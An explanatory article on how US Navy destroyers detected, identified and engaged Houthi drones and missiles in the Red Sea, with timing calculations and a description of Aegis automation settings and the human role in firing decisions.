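# Seconds to Decide: US Destroyers, Cruise Missiles and Automated Defense in the Red Sea

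## The destroyers, the missiles and the people who decide

Between October 2023 and 2025, US Navy destroyers shot down missiles and drones that the Houthis fired from Yemen over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. The Houthis are an Iran-backed armed movement that seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014. A modern destroyer can fire when a crew member orders a shot at a particular target, or when a target meets rules that the crew entered into the ship's computers beforehand. The Navy has not published the settings its ships used, so outsiders mostly have to infer how much a given shot depended on the rules and how much on a person's order. Some of the shots came very late. On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile got within about a mile of USS Gravely before the ship's short-range gun destroyed it.

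### Why the ships were there

USS Carney left Florida on 27 September 2023 for what some of the crew expected to be a quiet deployment. Ten days later Hamas attacked Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. On 19 October, according to the U.S. Navy, Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in ten hours. (The same account elsewhere dates the first engagement to 17 October.) On 16 November the Houthis announced that they would close the Bab al-Mandab strait and the waters around it to Israeli-linked ships, and to any warships protecting them, until Israel ended its invasion. Three days later, according to The Washington Institute, Houthis landed by helicopter on the car carrier Galaxy Leader and seized the ship and its crew. The strait leads to the Suez Canal, and the Navy's job was to keep that route open. By June 2024 the Houthis had targeted more than 50 vessels, according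 to *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor. They often used several types of weapon together. On 9 January 2024 the destroyer USS Laboon, other ships and carrier jets shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile fired in a single attack.

### Drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

Nobody outside Yemen and Iran has a firm inventory of these weapons. TWZ's *The Anti-Ship Missile Arsenal Houthis Are Firing Into The Red Sea*, which draws on work by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, lists six anti-ship ballistic missiles and six anti-ship cruise missiles, but cautions that it is unclear which types the Houthis have fired. The speeds and heights below come from Cranny-Evans's *Houthi maritime strike capabilities*. For the two missiles, these figures describe the Chinese and Iranian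 designs that the Houthi versions resemble. The last column is calculated from top speed.

| Threat | Example | Top speed | Height | Time to cover the last 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Samad-2, Samad-3 | about 250 km/h (70 m/s) | no figure; flies like a small aircraft | about 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| Cruise missile | C-802 | about 300 m/s, just under the speed of sound | 20–30 m, then 5–7 m on the final approach | about 33 seconds |
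| Anti-ship ballistic missile | Khalij Fars | about 1,030 m/s (Mach 3) in the final phase | a high arc, then a dive | about 10 seconds |

A drone gives the crew minutes, but they may spend much of that time identifying it. An active-duty officer says in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) that he can immediately identify a fast missile from Yemen, but "all these drones just act like airplanes", and airplanes may be friendly. A Samad drone also does less harm if it gets through, since it carries up to 18 kg of explosive, compared with a 165 kg warhead on the C-802 and 650 kg on the Khalij Fars.

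Cruise missiles give a ship little warning. The C-802 is sea-skimming in its last stretch, flying a few meters above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. The distance at which it comes into view is called the radar horizon. RUSI's *Securing the Red Sea* recounts that the Houthis have fired truck-launched missiles of this family at ships since 2016.

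A ballistic missile climbs far above the horizon, so a radar pointed the right way can detect it early. The main difficulty is its final descent, at perhaps three times the speed of sound. The Houthis were the first known to fire anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat, but the quality of their missiles is doubtful. TWZ judges some to be very low-end, with lower peak altitudes and speeds that make them easier to intercept. Iran says that a Khalij Fars came within 8 m of a moving target in 2013, but Sidharth Kaushal, a sea-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, told Cranny-Evans that the target was more likely cooperative.

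So a slower missile that stays below the horizon can leave a crew less time than the fastest one.

### The destroyer's layers

The ships in most of these cases belong to the Arleigh Burke class, which carries a crew of 329 in one common version, according to the U.S. Navy. Aegis, the combat system, links their radar, computers and weapons. The weapons form a layered defense, in which each is meant to catch what the previous one missed. From the outside in:

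- Standard Missiles. The SM-2 is the main air-defense missile. In the U.S. Navy's *Standard Missile* fact sheet its range is up to 90 nautical miles (167 km) for the medium-range versions and 100–200 nautical miles (185–370 km) for the larger Block IV. The SM-6 can hit targets beyond the ship's horizon when other sensors supply the tracking data, and the fact sheet has no range for it.
- Evolved Sea Sparrow, a smaller and very agile missile for use against fast, low-flying cruise missiles. The range is classified in the U.S. Navy's *Evolved Seasparrow Missile Block 1 (ESSM) (RIM 162D)* fact sheet; CSIS, a Washington think tank, puts it at around 50 km.
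- The five-inch gun. It fires 16 to 20 rounds a minute out to 13 nautical miles (24 km), by the U.S. Navy's *MK 45* fact sheet. That is how far an ordinary shell reaches. The distance at which the gun has a fair chance of hitting a small, fast missile must be a good deal shorter.
- Jamming and decoys, for which the Navy's fact sheets offer no range. The decoy in the U.S. Navy's *MK 53* fact sheet, called Nulka, is a hovering rocket that transmits a large, ship-like radar echo and draws the missile away.
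- Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that can find, track and fire at close targets by itself. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts its range at 5 km down to 300 m, with low effectiveness beyond a few kilometers and inside 500 m. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* is less generous and has a maximum effective range of 1,625 yards, or about 1.5 km. A C-802 at top speed covers that in five seconds.

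The longest ranges on the list somewhat overstate the ship's reach. An SM-2 guided by the ship's own radar cannot engage a sea-skimming missile until it rises above the horizon, so most of the 167 km range is unusable against it. Nulka decoys work on missiles that home by radar, but the Houthi ballistic missiles appear to carry optical or infrared seekers, and the Samad has no seeker for a jammer to confuse.

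Equipment also varies from ship to ship. Destroyers up to hull number 80 have a shorter-barrelled five-inch gun than later ones. The destroyers based in Spain carry an extra defense against cruise missiles on a rear mount, in addition to the Phalanx at the bow, as described in TWZ's *Spain-Based American Destroyers Are Sporting This Unique Electronic Warfare System*. USS Pinckney was the first destroyer of its version to receive a newer jamming suite, according to Naval News' *US Navy works to strengthen ‘non-kinetic’ shield*.

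Why bother with so many weapons? Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, works out the benefit with a deliberately simple formula. Let $P_K$ be the chance that one layer destroys one incoming missile, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the number of missiles. The chance of destroying every one of them is

$$P_{RA} = [1-(1-P_K)^{N_L}]^{N_T}$$

The inner part is the chance that at least one layer stops a given missile, and the outer exponent accounts for the ship having to stop them all. With five missiles and a 70% chance that each layer stops a given missile, one layer stops the whole raid about 17% of the time, two layers 62% and three layers 87%.

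The formula makes the strong assumption that the layers fail independently. Bath argues that mixing technologies makes independence more plausible, since a weakness that defeats one kind of defensive missile may not defeat a decoy. But if the crew has dismissed the incoming missile as a false echo or mistaken it for a friendly jet, every layer that needs their order fails together.

### Who is on watch

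The crew fights the ship from the combat information center (CIC), a dim room full of screens. Ziezulewicz writes that 10 to 20 people are on watch there at any time, under a tactical action officer (TAO). The air-warfare watchstanders track what is in the air and may flag an inbound missile and approve the orders to fire. Others match electronic signals to contacts, track surface vessels and watch for submarines. A retired cruiser captain described people listening to a different radio circuit in each ear, in a room that would look calm to a visitor.

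Authority to fire starts with the captain, who answers for the ship. A captain cannot sit in the CIC day and night for months, so he or she can delegate that authority to the TAO, who may then give weapons release (the step that permits a weapon to fire at a given target) without first finding the captain. How the two divide this authority matters a good deal when a cruise missile is half a minute away, but the officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz did not explain how captains in the Red Sea handled it.

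Experience on the watch is uneven. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that it is "a miracle" if the same team stays together from basic training to deployment, because some members move on to other postings first. He also said the systems the team depends on regularly stop working.

### One engagement, step by step

The first sign a destroyer's crew can get of an incoming cruise missile is a radar echo, but sand and heat in the air over the Red Sea produce false ones. Some appear as long streaks that look like something closing on the ship at 780 knots, then vanish. Watchstanders learn to discard these false returns. The former destroyer captain worried that they do it so routinely that "you could end up dropping a missile".

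If the echo persists, Aegis builds a track, which is a running record of one object's position, course and speed, plus any information the system has on its type and identity. The track becomes more accurate as the missile approaches and the radar takes more measurements. But most weapons need what Bath calls a "fire-control-quality" track, which is better than a surveillance track. To produce one, the radar has to spend more time on that object, often with more frequent updates.

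The next step is identification. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft and reads a coded reply that marks it as friendly. Stored rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, set what further evidence the system needs before it labels a track. The TAO will also "hook and look", which means selecting the track on the screen and working out what it is. The former captain gave the example of an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying toward the carrier at 340 knots, which is probably a returning F/A-18. In the Red Sea, a drone might be at the same bearing and range but lower, and the watchstanders or the radar can swap the two tracks. He called the checking hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Nearby ships share their tracks over a data link, and one ship can force a label onto a track even if another disagrees.

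Once a track has been identified, Aegis compares it with doctrine, and a person or the system has to decide how to respond. In the Navy's outline of the sequence in *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), operators select the weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the intercept point. Aegis also has settings that don't require a separate order for each shot. The crew may also have to confer with other ships before firing. The Associated Press found that Laboon's sailors sometimes had only seconds to confirm a launch, confer and open fire.

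Anyone outside has to get indoors before a missile launch. On Carney in October 2023, the crew was told to "clear the weatherdecks". Justin Parker, a radar technician who was in his berthing, remembered wondering what that meant, and immediately afterwards he heard missiles leaving the ship. The warning is needed because a launch can burn people on deck. On Laboon, repeated launches had burned away the paint around the missile hatches, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

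The computer now loads a common time and set of coordinates into the missile while it is still in the launcher, and then the motor ignites. Depending on the missile type, the ship may keep sending target data or steering commands until the missile finds the target with its seeker and homes in.

The last job is to find out whether the shot worked. Confirming a kill saves the ammunition of the inner layers, but doing so wrongly lets a missile through. This can be hard to tell, even later. In October 2016 USS Mason, off Yemen, fired two SM-2s and an Evolved Sea Sparrow and launched a Nulka decoy against two cruise missiles. One cruise missile crashed into the sea for reasons that remain unclear, and CSIS cannot say whether the Sea Sparrow, the second SM-2 or the decoy stopped the other.

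### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon with a human in the loop fires only after someone approves that engagement. For example, an SM-2 stays in its cell until a watchstander sees a track marked hostile, selects the missile and gives the order to fire.

With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless the person watching stops it. One example is the fire control for an older version of Sea Sparrow, which the National Research Council described as automatic and "manned only to intervene".

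People are involved in both arrangements, since even with an automatic system someone decided beforehand what it should treat as a target and someone switched it on. But if an operator in the loop is slow or distracted, the ship may fail to shoot at a real missile, whereas if an operator on the loop is, it may shoot at a friendly aircraft that a quicker person would have spared. One destroyer can also use both arrangements at once, with its long-range missiles fired only on an order and its Phalanx free to fire automatically, so knowing that the crew was at its stations is not enough to determine which arrangement applied to a given shot.

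## USS Mason and USS Carney: what "9 to 20 seconds" measured

A person can stay in the loop only if the attack leaves time for an order. Three Navy officers have publicly given figures for that time, ranging from nine to 20 seconds, but all three were talking about ballistic missiles. None gave a figure for cruise missiles, although a cruise missile got within a mile of Gravely. Outsiders have to calculate the time for cruise missiles from assumed speeds and heights.

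### Mason: nine to 15 seconds for the captain

In February 2024, O'Donnell interviewed Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, for *Inside look at U.S. Navy response to Houthi Red Sea attacks*, a report for the CBS program 60 Minutes. She asked how much time passes between a Houthi launch and the missile's arrival at a US ship. Cooper answered with the time a captain has to decide, rather than the missile's total flight time. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he said an anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour (1,340 m/s), and that a captain with one coming at his ship "has about 9 to 15 seconds to make a decision".

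Those seconds cover only part of a long-range missile's flight, though a viewer could easily take them for all of it. At the speed Cooper gave, a missile travels only 12 to 20 km in 9 to 15 seconds. The broadcast credited some of the Houthis' ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 miles (480 km), a distance that would take six minutes to fly at that speed.

Cmdr. Justin Smith was the captain of USS Mason, one of four US warships in the area that had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles. Asked how quickly he could see them, he said "anywhere from one to two minutes out", and that this gave him "the 9 to 15 seconds as the captain of this ship" to decide what to do. The often-quoted seconds are therefore only part of the warning time. The rest presumably goes on tracking the missile, predicting where it will come down and flying an interceptor out to meet it, though Smith didn't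 give a breakdown.

Cooper spoke at his headquarters in Bahrain and Smith spoke at sea, yet they gave the same range. Smith also said "the 9 to 15 seconds", as if his listeners already knew the number. The range may be a Navy planning figure, or may have come up earlier in the visit. Either way, the two statements shouldn't count as independent measurements.

### Carney: nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish"

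Cmdr. Jeremy Robertson, the captain of USS Carney, spoke to reporters on 20 May 2024, the day after his ship returned to Florida. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, quotes him describing the steps. The crew checks whether the missile is inbound and whether it is in the envelope, the region the ship's weapons can reach, then quickly makes sure that nobody is on deck. "Honestly from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," he said. Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) also applies the figure to ballistic missiles.

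A missile launched by the Houthis is not always heading for the destroyer. Robertson recalled days when the Houthis launched something and nothing reached the Red Sea. Cooper said that the overwhelming majority of the weapons were aimed at merchant ships and only a small percentage at US warships. A destroyer's crew may therefore find that a missile is coming down near a tanker some distance away, and must then work out whether an interceptor can reach it in time.

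Robertson's range covers more than the captain's choice that Smith described, because it includes clearing the deck. Yet both ranges start at nine seconds, as though the extra steps added no time in the fastest cases. Perhaps the steps overlap, with one person calling people inside while another is still checking the track. In Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*, a Carney sailor remembers hearing missiles leave immediately after the deck call in October 2023, which would fit that explanation. Or Robertson may have been giving round numbers from memory. He didn't say what event started the clock, and neither did Cooper or Smith.

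The three officers also do not make it entirely clear who or what fired. Cooper spoke of a captain deciding whether to shoot, and the 60 Minutes narration placed the decision to fire in the CIC. Both are fairly good signs that people ordered these shots. Robertson instead emphasized that he needed complete confidence in his TAOs, his watch teams and the systems that detect the missile and protect the ship. That sounds like a captain who had delegated a good deal, but he declined to discuss which weapons Carney had used and didn't describe their settings. The captain's decision in those seconds could also have been whether to stop an automatic engagement. The quotations fit that reading less naturally, but they don't rule it out.

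### Minutes, seconds, and under eight seconds

Other accounts are less precise. In Good Morning America's *What it's like aboard a US warship on the front lines*, a visiting reporter recounts that Lieutenant (junior grade) James Rodney, an officer on Gravely, said the crew has minutes and sometimes just seconds to react to a possible threat. The reporter doesn't specify the threat. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Laboon's sailors sometimes had only seconds when facing barrages moving "near or beyond the speed of sound". That description covers both cruise and ballistic missiles, but the article doesn't give the number of seconds.

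CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, a written companion to the broadcast, reports that crews often have only seconds to choose whether and how to engage a threat "like a Houthi drone or ballistic missile". But a Samad drone flying at 70 m/s takes about six minutes to cover 25 km, so a crew has just seconds only if it detects the drone late or is slow to identify it.

The shortest figure comes from *Decision-Making and Cultural Factors in Combat* (Simoneau-Byrne, Saliou and colleagues, 2025), a French Naval Academy study that questioned officers from several navies and concluded that decision windows for defensive fire were "often under 5–8 seconds". The figure deserves little weight because the paper doesn't give the number of respondents, separate missiles from drones or define when the window opens and closes. It also reports the views of Spanish crews but notes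 elsewhere that Spain declined to join Aspides, the EU's defensive mission in the Red Sea, so some respondents may have been describing other deployments.

The findings on authority are more useful. Anglo-American crews felt freer to engage, and cited flatter command structures and authority delegated in advance. Italian and Spanish crews described more centralized chains of command that relied heavily on direct confirmation from national authorities. Eight seconds is too short to get that confirmation, so if both findings are right, either the authorities had given permission before the missile appeared, or the officers who needed confirmation were thinking of slower encounters. Respondents also worried about drones with unclear IFF replies and about the political consequences of hitting the wrong target, which would tend to slow an officer down.

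### What the crew does before the seconds begin

A crew can decide in nine seconds partly because it has done much of the work earlier. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) describes the crew of USS Stockdale using threat analysis from a naval base before a Houthi attack. Cooper said they did so at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship went into danger, and called the help a "game changer".

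Houthi reconnaissance drones sometimes gave crews warning of a missile attack. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group, told 60 Minutes that his ships would detect a drone and then come under attack from a ballistic or cruise missile five or 10 minutes later. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to refine their aim. A crew that has just seen such a drone can call the captain to the CIC and get people off the deck before there is a missile to track. Nobody said how regularly this happened, and crews learn to relax when drones appear and no attack follows.

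The former destroyer captain who spoke to Ziezulewicz said the crew also has to prepare the radar by matching its clutter settings to the ship's exact location and allowing for temperature and the amount of sand in the air. If the settings are wrong, the crew may waste its seconds on false echoes. He said the ships also have to agree on a label for every inbound threat, which means "a lot of track coordination" in the background in very little time.

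Lieutenant (junior grade) Haven Vickers, Carney's anti-submarine warfare officer, told the Navy that the crew fell back on "every single training experience" from before the deployment. The French Naval Academy's respondents similarly thought that experience and simulated drills contributed more to accurate reactions than purely technical training.

### A cruise missile, worked through

The numbers below are an illustration and not Navy data. They rest on five assumptions:

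- The missile flies straight at the ship at 1,100 km/h (306 m/s). Tollast, in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives roughly that speed for Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2.
- It stays 5 m above the water the whole way.
- The ship's radar sits 15 m above the water and detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon.
- The crew wants to destroy it eight nautical miles (14.8 km) away. SOFX's *US Navy destroyer deploys CIWS to neutralize incoming Houthi missile*, relaying CNN, reports that destroyers had made their earlier intercepts at eight miles or more.
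- The interceptor averages 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound.

At this speed the missile covers a nautical mile in six seconds and eight of them in 48. How much earlier the radar can detect it depends on the radar horizon. Picture a straight line from the antenna that just grazes the sea. By Pythagoras, the distance from the antenna to the grazing point is very nearly $\sqrt{2Rh}$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $h$ the antenna's height. Air normally bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is. With heights in meters and distance in kilometers, that gives $4.12\sqrt{h}$. The missile has a grazing distance of its own on the far side, so the two add up:

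$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

For a radar at 15 m and a missile at 5 m, $d$ is about 25 km. The missile covers that distance in 82 seconds, which is the longest warning the ship's own radar can give under these assumptions. Unusual layers of warm or humid air can lengthen or shorten the distance.

The crew doesn't get all 82 seconds. Let $D$ be the distance at which the radar detects the missile, $x$ the distance at which the interceptor should meet it, $v$ the missile's speed and $u$ the interceptor's average speed. The time left for everything the crew and computers do before launch is

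$$t = \frac{D-x}{v} - \frac{x}{u}$$

The missile takes just under 34 seconds to fly from the horizon to the intercept point, and the interceptor takes a little over 17 seconds to get there from the ship. That leaves about 16 seconds for detection, identification and weapons release. The decision window, the time between having a usable track and the last moment an order can still help, is shorter. If the radar takes six seconds to produce a track good enough to shoot with, the TAO has about 10 seconds to decide.

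Sixteen happens to fall between nine and 20. This is a coincidence, and nobody should read it as confirmation of what the officers said. Small changes to the assumptions move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Time left before launch |
|---|---|
| None | 16 seconds |
| Missile flies at 20 m until it is past the intercept point | 47 seconds |
| Missile flies at 600 mph (268 m/s) | 21 seconds |
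| Missile flies at 680 m/s, about Mach 2 (hypothetical) | none; the interceptor arrives 2 seconds late |
| Radar detects the missile 3 km late | 7 seconds |
| Radar detects the missile at 20 km | none |
| "Eight miles" means ordinary miles (12.9 km) | 25 seconds |
| Intercept at 10 km | 38 seconds |

The 600 mph figure comes from RallyPoint's *Cruise missile attacks on Navy ships will likely warrant rare combat ribbons*, which is about the 2016 attacks off Yemen. According to Tollast, Evolved Sea Sparrow intercepts are common at ten kilometers.

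The missile's height matters most. A C-802 flies this low only on its final approach, so the radar may detect it well beyond 25 km, and the example probably understates the available time. However, the example also assumes that the radar detects the missile at the first possible instant, which overstates the time. Each kilometer the missile travels undetected takes away a little over three seconds, so five kilometers would use up all 16 seconds.

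If the crew uses up those seconds, the ship loses only the chance to hit the missile at eight nautical miles (about 15 km). If the crew could fire the instant the missile crossed the horizon, the interceptor would meet it 18.5 km out. After that, each second of delay brings the meeting point about 225 m closer. A crew that took 30 seconds would still intercept the missile at nearly 12 km, and one that took a full minute would do so at 5 km. A longer delay leaves fewer layers of defense if the shot misses, because a missile 5 km away is 16 seconds from the ship.

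### Second shots and several missiles

A crew that wants to see whether its first interceptor has worked before firing another needs much more time. If the first one misses at eight nautical miles and the crew takes five seconds to notice and fire again, the second interceptor meets the missile at 9.8 km, still a comfortable distance. But if the crew wants the second interceptor to meet the missile at eight nautical miles, the first has to leave the ship about 14 seconds before the missile comes over the horizon. The ship's own radar can't detect the missile that early, so the crew would need tracking data from another source, such as an E-2 Hawkeye radar plane, which Tollast says can detect low-flying cruise missiles several hundred kilometers from their target. At 200 km, a missile of this speed is nearly 11 minutes away.

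The other way to get a second chance is to fire two interceptors at once. This takes almost no extra time, but it uses up the ship's missiles faster. By February 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 Standard Missiles in the Red Sea, at up to $4 million each. Robertson told reporters that a destroyer's magazine is not endless, and that Carney's crew had used the five-inch gun against some targets that flew predictably enough.

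The same formula gives a rough check on the ballistic-missile figures, under the simplifying assumption that the missile flies in a straight line at Cooper's speed. One minute before impact, the missile is 80 km away. To intercept it 20 km from the ship, the crew must launch within about 22 seconds, which is roughly what the officers described. With two minutes' warning, the crew would have 82 seconds, far more than Smith's 15. One possible explanation is that crews use the extra warning to intercept the missile farther away. Intercepting it at 50 km would leave them 24 seconds.

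A ship doesn't have to fire automatically at a single subsonic cruise missile detected on time, because a person who needs 15 or even 30 seconds can still order a useful shot. Several missiles at once are harder to handle. If five cruise missiles crossed the horizon together and the crew dealt with them one at a time, at the nine seconds per decision that officers quoted for ballistic missiles, the fifth interceptor would launch after 45 seconds and meet its target 8.4 km from the ship. At 15 seconds per decision, it would launch after 75 seconds and meet its target at 1.7 km, about where Phalanx takes over. A real watch team would work on several tracks in parallel, or the TAO could approve them as a group. Either would save time, but group approval would also give each track less scrutiny.

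Late detection reduces a crew's time to respond in much the same way. If watchstanders dismiss a real missile as clutter until it is 8 km away, they have 26 seconds to impact. An interceptor fired at once would stop it at 5.9 km, but one fired after 16 seconds would not reach it until it was 2.3 km away. If that intercept failed, the crew would have less than eight seconds to try anything else.

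## Aegis: how a ship can fire with or without an order for each shot

A crew can save most of those seconds by deciding beforehand what it will shoot at. Sailors store that decision as a rule in Aegis. When a track meets the rule, Aegis can do anything from showing a suggestion on a screen to launching a missile with no further order, depending on the setting. Navy officers have described in some detail how this works but have said very little about which settings the ships off Yemen used.

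### Doctrine statements

Doctrine usually means written guidance for people. In Aegis, a doctrine statement is an if-then rule that the computer applies to tracks. An operator loads it at a console, according to Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*. Montgomery, a Navy commander who wrote the paper at the Naval War College, lists five kinds of criteria:

- Position: range, bearing, altitude or map coordinates. With a range and two bearings, the crew can mark out an area.
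- Movement: course, speed, whether the track is inbound or outbound, and its closest point of approach, meaning how near it will pass if it holds its course.
- Identity: the label on the track, such as friendly or hostile.
- The IFF reply, if there is one.
- Category: air, surface or underwater.

She took the list from a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. The software has changed a lot since then, so a current ship may offer more criteria.

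Besides setting rules for weapons, crews use doctrine to identify tracks and to control what their screens display, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021. Druggan, a former destroyer captain, was then running the Missile Defense Agency's sea-based program. A mistake in one kind of rule can affect how another works. If an identification rule wrongly labels an incoming missile as friendly, a weapons rule that exempts friendly tracks will not apply to it.

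The ship's Aegis operators write the statements. Before a deployment, they obtain the characteristics of likely threats in the region, then write some general rules and some for particular threats. The rules also specify which sectors the radar should concentrate on. Montgomery writes that crews should update the rules when they move to another region, so a destroyer going from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea would need new ones.

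The captain presumably has to approve any rule that can lead to a launch. Druggan told CSIS that captains have several levels of control to choose from because they are accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship. A rule has no effect until someone activates it. A crew could write one for a large missile raid, leave it inactive for weeks, and activate it from a console when the captain or the TAO expected a raid.

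### One rule and three tracks

Suppose a destroyer is in the southern Red Sea with Yemen to its east, and the crew wants a rule for sea-skimming cruise missiles. This one is an invention, numbers included:

*If an air track is between bearings 020 and 140, within 30 km, below 100 m and faster than 200 m/s, and if it will pass within 2 km of the ship and gives no friendly IFF reply, then engage it with an Evolved Sea Sparrow.*

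Three tracks now appear: a cruise missile, an F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and a streak of clutter at 780 knots. The jet's height and speed, and the clutter, come from what the former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz.

| Test | Cruise missile | Returning F/A-18 | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing 020–140 | 070, meets it | 075, meets it | 080, meets it |
| Within 30 km | 24 km, meets it | 28 km, meets it | 20 km, meets it |
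| Below 100 m | 5 m, meets it | about 3,000 m, fails | 30 m, meets it |
| Faster than 200 m/s | 306 m/s, meets it | 175 m/s, fails | 401 m/s, meets it |
| Will pass within 2 km | heading straight in, meets it | 6 km away, fails | heading straight in, meets it |
| No friendly IFF reply | no reply, meets it | friendly reply, fails | no reply, meets it |
| Result | engage | leave alone | engage |

The jet is quite safe under this rule. Even if its IFF equipment broke, it would still fail on height, speed and distance.

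That changes if the crew wants the same rule to catch drones. A Samad flies at about 70 m/s and looks much like a small aircraft, so the crew lowers the minimum speed to 50 m/s and raises the maximum height to 4,000 m. The jet now meets both conditions. If the carrier is directly behind the destroyer, the jet will also pass within 2 km, and only its IFF reply will protect it.

The clutter meets every test because the computer registers it as a low, fast object heading for the ship. The crew can tell it is clutter when it suddenly disappears, since a real object at 780 knots would keep coming and cover the 20 km in 50 seconds. They could wait a few seconds to see whether the track lasts, but the real missile gets 306 m closer every second. They could also add an upper speed limit of 350 m/s, which would exclude this clutter and still catch a C-802, but would also exclude any supersonic cruise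 missile.

Ideally, the radar's processing discards the streak before it becomes a track at all.

### From manual to Auto-Special

The setting determines what happens to a track that meets the rule. Druggan described four settings to CSIS. The last column below is partly inference from his description of the controls.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the person does | How the person can stop the shot |
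|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and calculates the intercept | Chooses the target and weapon, and orders the shot | Don't order it |
| Semi-auto | Also suggests an action | Accepts or rejects the suggestion | Don't accept it |
| Auto | Prepares the engagement up to the launch, and in some cases launches | Approves the launch or, in those cases, watches | Withhold approval, or veto the engagement |
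| Auto-Special | Carries the engagement through to the launch | Activates the rule and setting beforehand, then watches | Veto the engagement, change the setting or disable the launchers |

Druggan said that in Auto, the system goes "all the way to pushing the button" and in some cases can push it too. He said the crew can choose whether to keep a person in the loop at the end, so a sailor's report that the ship was "in auto" doesn't show whether anyone ordered the shot. Auto-Special is less ambiguous. Druggan described it as full auto and "very special", and said crews use it only in certain situations.

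Other writers use different names. In *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, Scharre calls a system semi-autonomous if a person is in the loop and supervised autonomous if a person is on the loop. Montgomery applies these terms to Aegis. Under them, manual and semi-auto are semi-autonomous, Auto-Special is supervised autonomous, and auto could be either. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, refers only to an "automated or automatic mode". His description in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) could fit either of Druggan's last two settings.

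Rich Calabrese, a manager at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, used "in the loop" more loosely. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, he said there is really no time for the operator to be in the loop, but then described an operator "in the loop" who knows what the system is doing and can veto it. He called this command by negation, and by Scharre's definitions that operator is on the loop.

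The ships may differ as well, so a description of one destroyer could be slightly wrong for another. Druggan said in 2021 that the fleet was getting down to three main versions of the Aegis software, from about 13 a dozen years earlier, and that one of them was receiving two significant upgrades a year.

In Auto-Special, a watchstander has to veto a shot before the launch. In the earlier cruise missile example, the radar took six seconds to produce a good enough track, so a watchstander who noticed the track immediately would have about six seconds to act. Work writes that crews can quickly return Aegis to human control, and that this is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. It would be easiest when the crew knows in advance that jets are returning, because the TAO can change the setting before the first one appears.

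### The key that disables the launchers

Whatever the setting, no missile leaves the vertical launchers unless a physical switch allows it. Montgomery, citing Scharre, calls it the Fire Inhibit Switch and describes it as a keyed, analogue switch that enables or disables the launchers. Druggan called it the "fire integrity switch" and said that the watchstanders control it. He described the same function, so the two names almost certainly refer to one device.

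Aegis can therefore launch a missile by itself only after someone has activated a rule in a setting that permits automatic fire and turned the key. With the key off, a ship in Auto-Special can detect a cruise missile, match it to the rule and select a weapon, but it can't launch. In manual, nothing launches until a person orders it, even with the key on.

A captain in the Red Sea who may have nine seconds to decide has a good reason to leave the key in the firing position, so even a photograph of it there would not show that Aegis was free to fire by itself.

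If the crew turns the key late, the intercept happens closer to the ship. In the cruise missile example, each second of delay brought it about 225 m closer, so a crew that spent five seconds on the key would bring it 1.1 km closer. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack on USS Nitze near a Chinese-held reef. The key is off, and Aegis needs an operator's permission to engage. The crew launches missiles too late, and the attack destroys the ship. She wrote the story to support her argument, and its incoming missiles fly at Mach 3, more than three times as fast as a C-802.

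The switch can't recall a missile that has launched. It also shouldn't affect Phalanx, which doesn't use the vertical launchers and has its own settings.

### Why crews keep an order in the chain

Montgomery writes that the Navy does not operate Aegis without a person in the process. Crews build a deliberate break into the doctrine statements before the engagement, and the switch adds another. She found two explanations in her interviews with Aegis operators. They thought a person, specifically the captain, should always decide whether to use lethal force. They also didn't trust Aegis enough to let it fire with a person only supervising, partly because they didn't understand how the statements interacted and partly because they knew the radar made mistakes. One interviewee had taught air defense at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, so at least one of them knew the system well.

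Interactions between rules could go wrong. Suppose one rule exempts every track with a friendly IFF reply, while a second rule, written in a hurry for drones, has no IFF test. A jet that sends a friendly reply can still meet the second rule's criteria. Unless Aegis gives the first rule priority, the jet is a target, even though anyone who read only that rule would have thought it was safe.

Friendly aircraft were a constant worry near the carriers. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during a Houthi attack. Airliners are a concern too. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Work attributes the mistake to cognitive overload among the ship's commanders, who were dealing with threats from aircraft and gunboats near a commercial airway. He thinks better automation might have prevented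 it.

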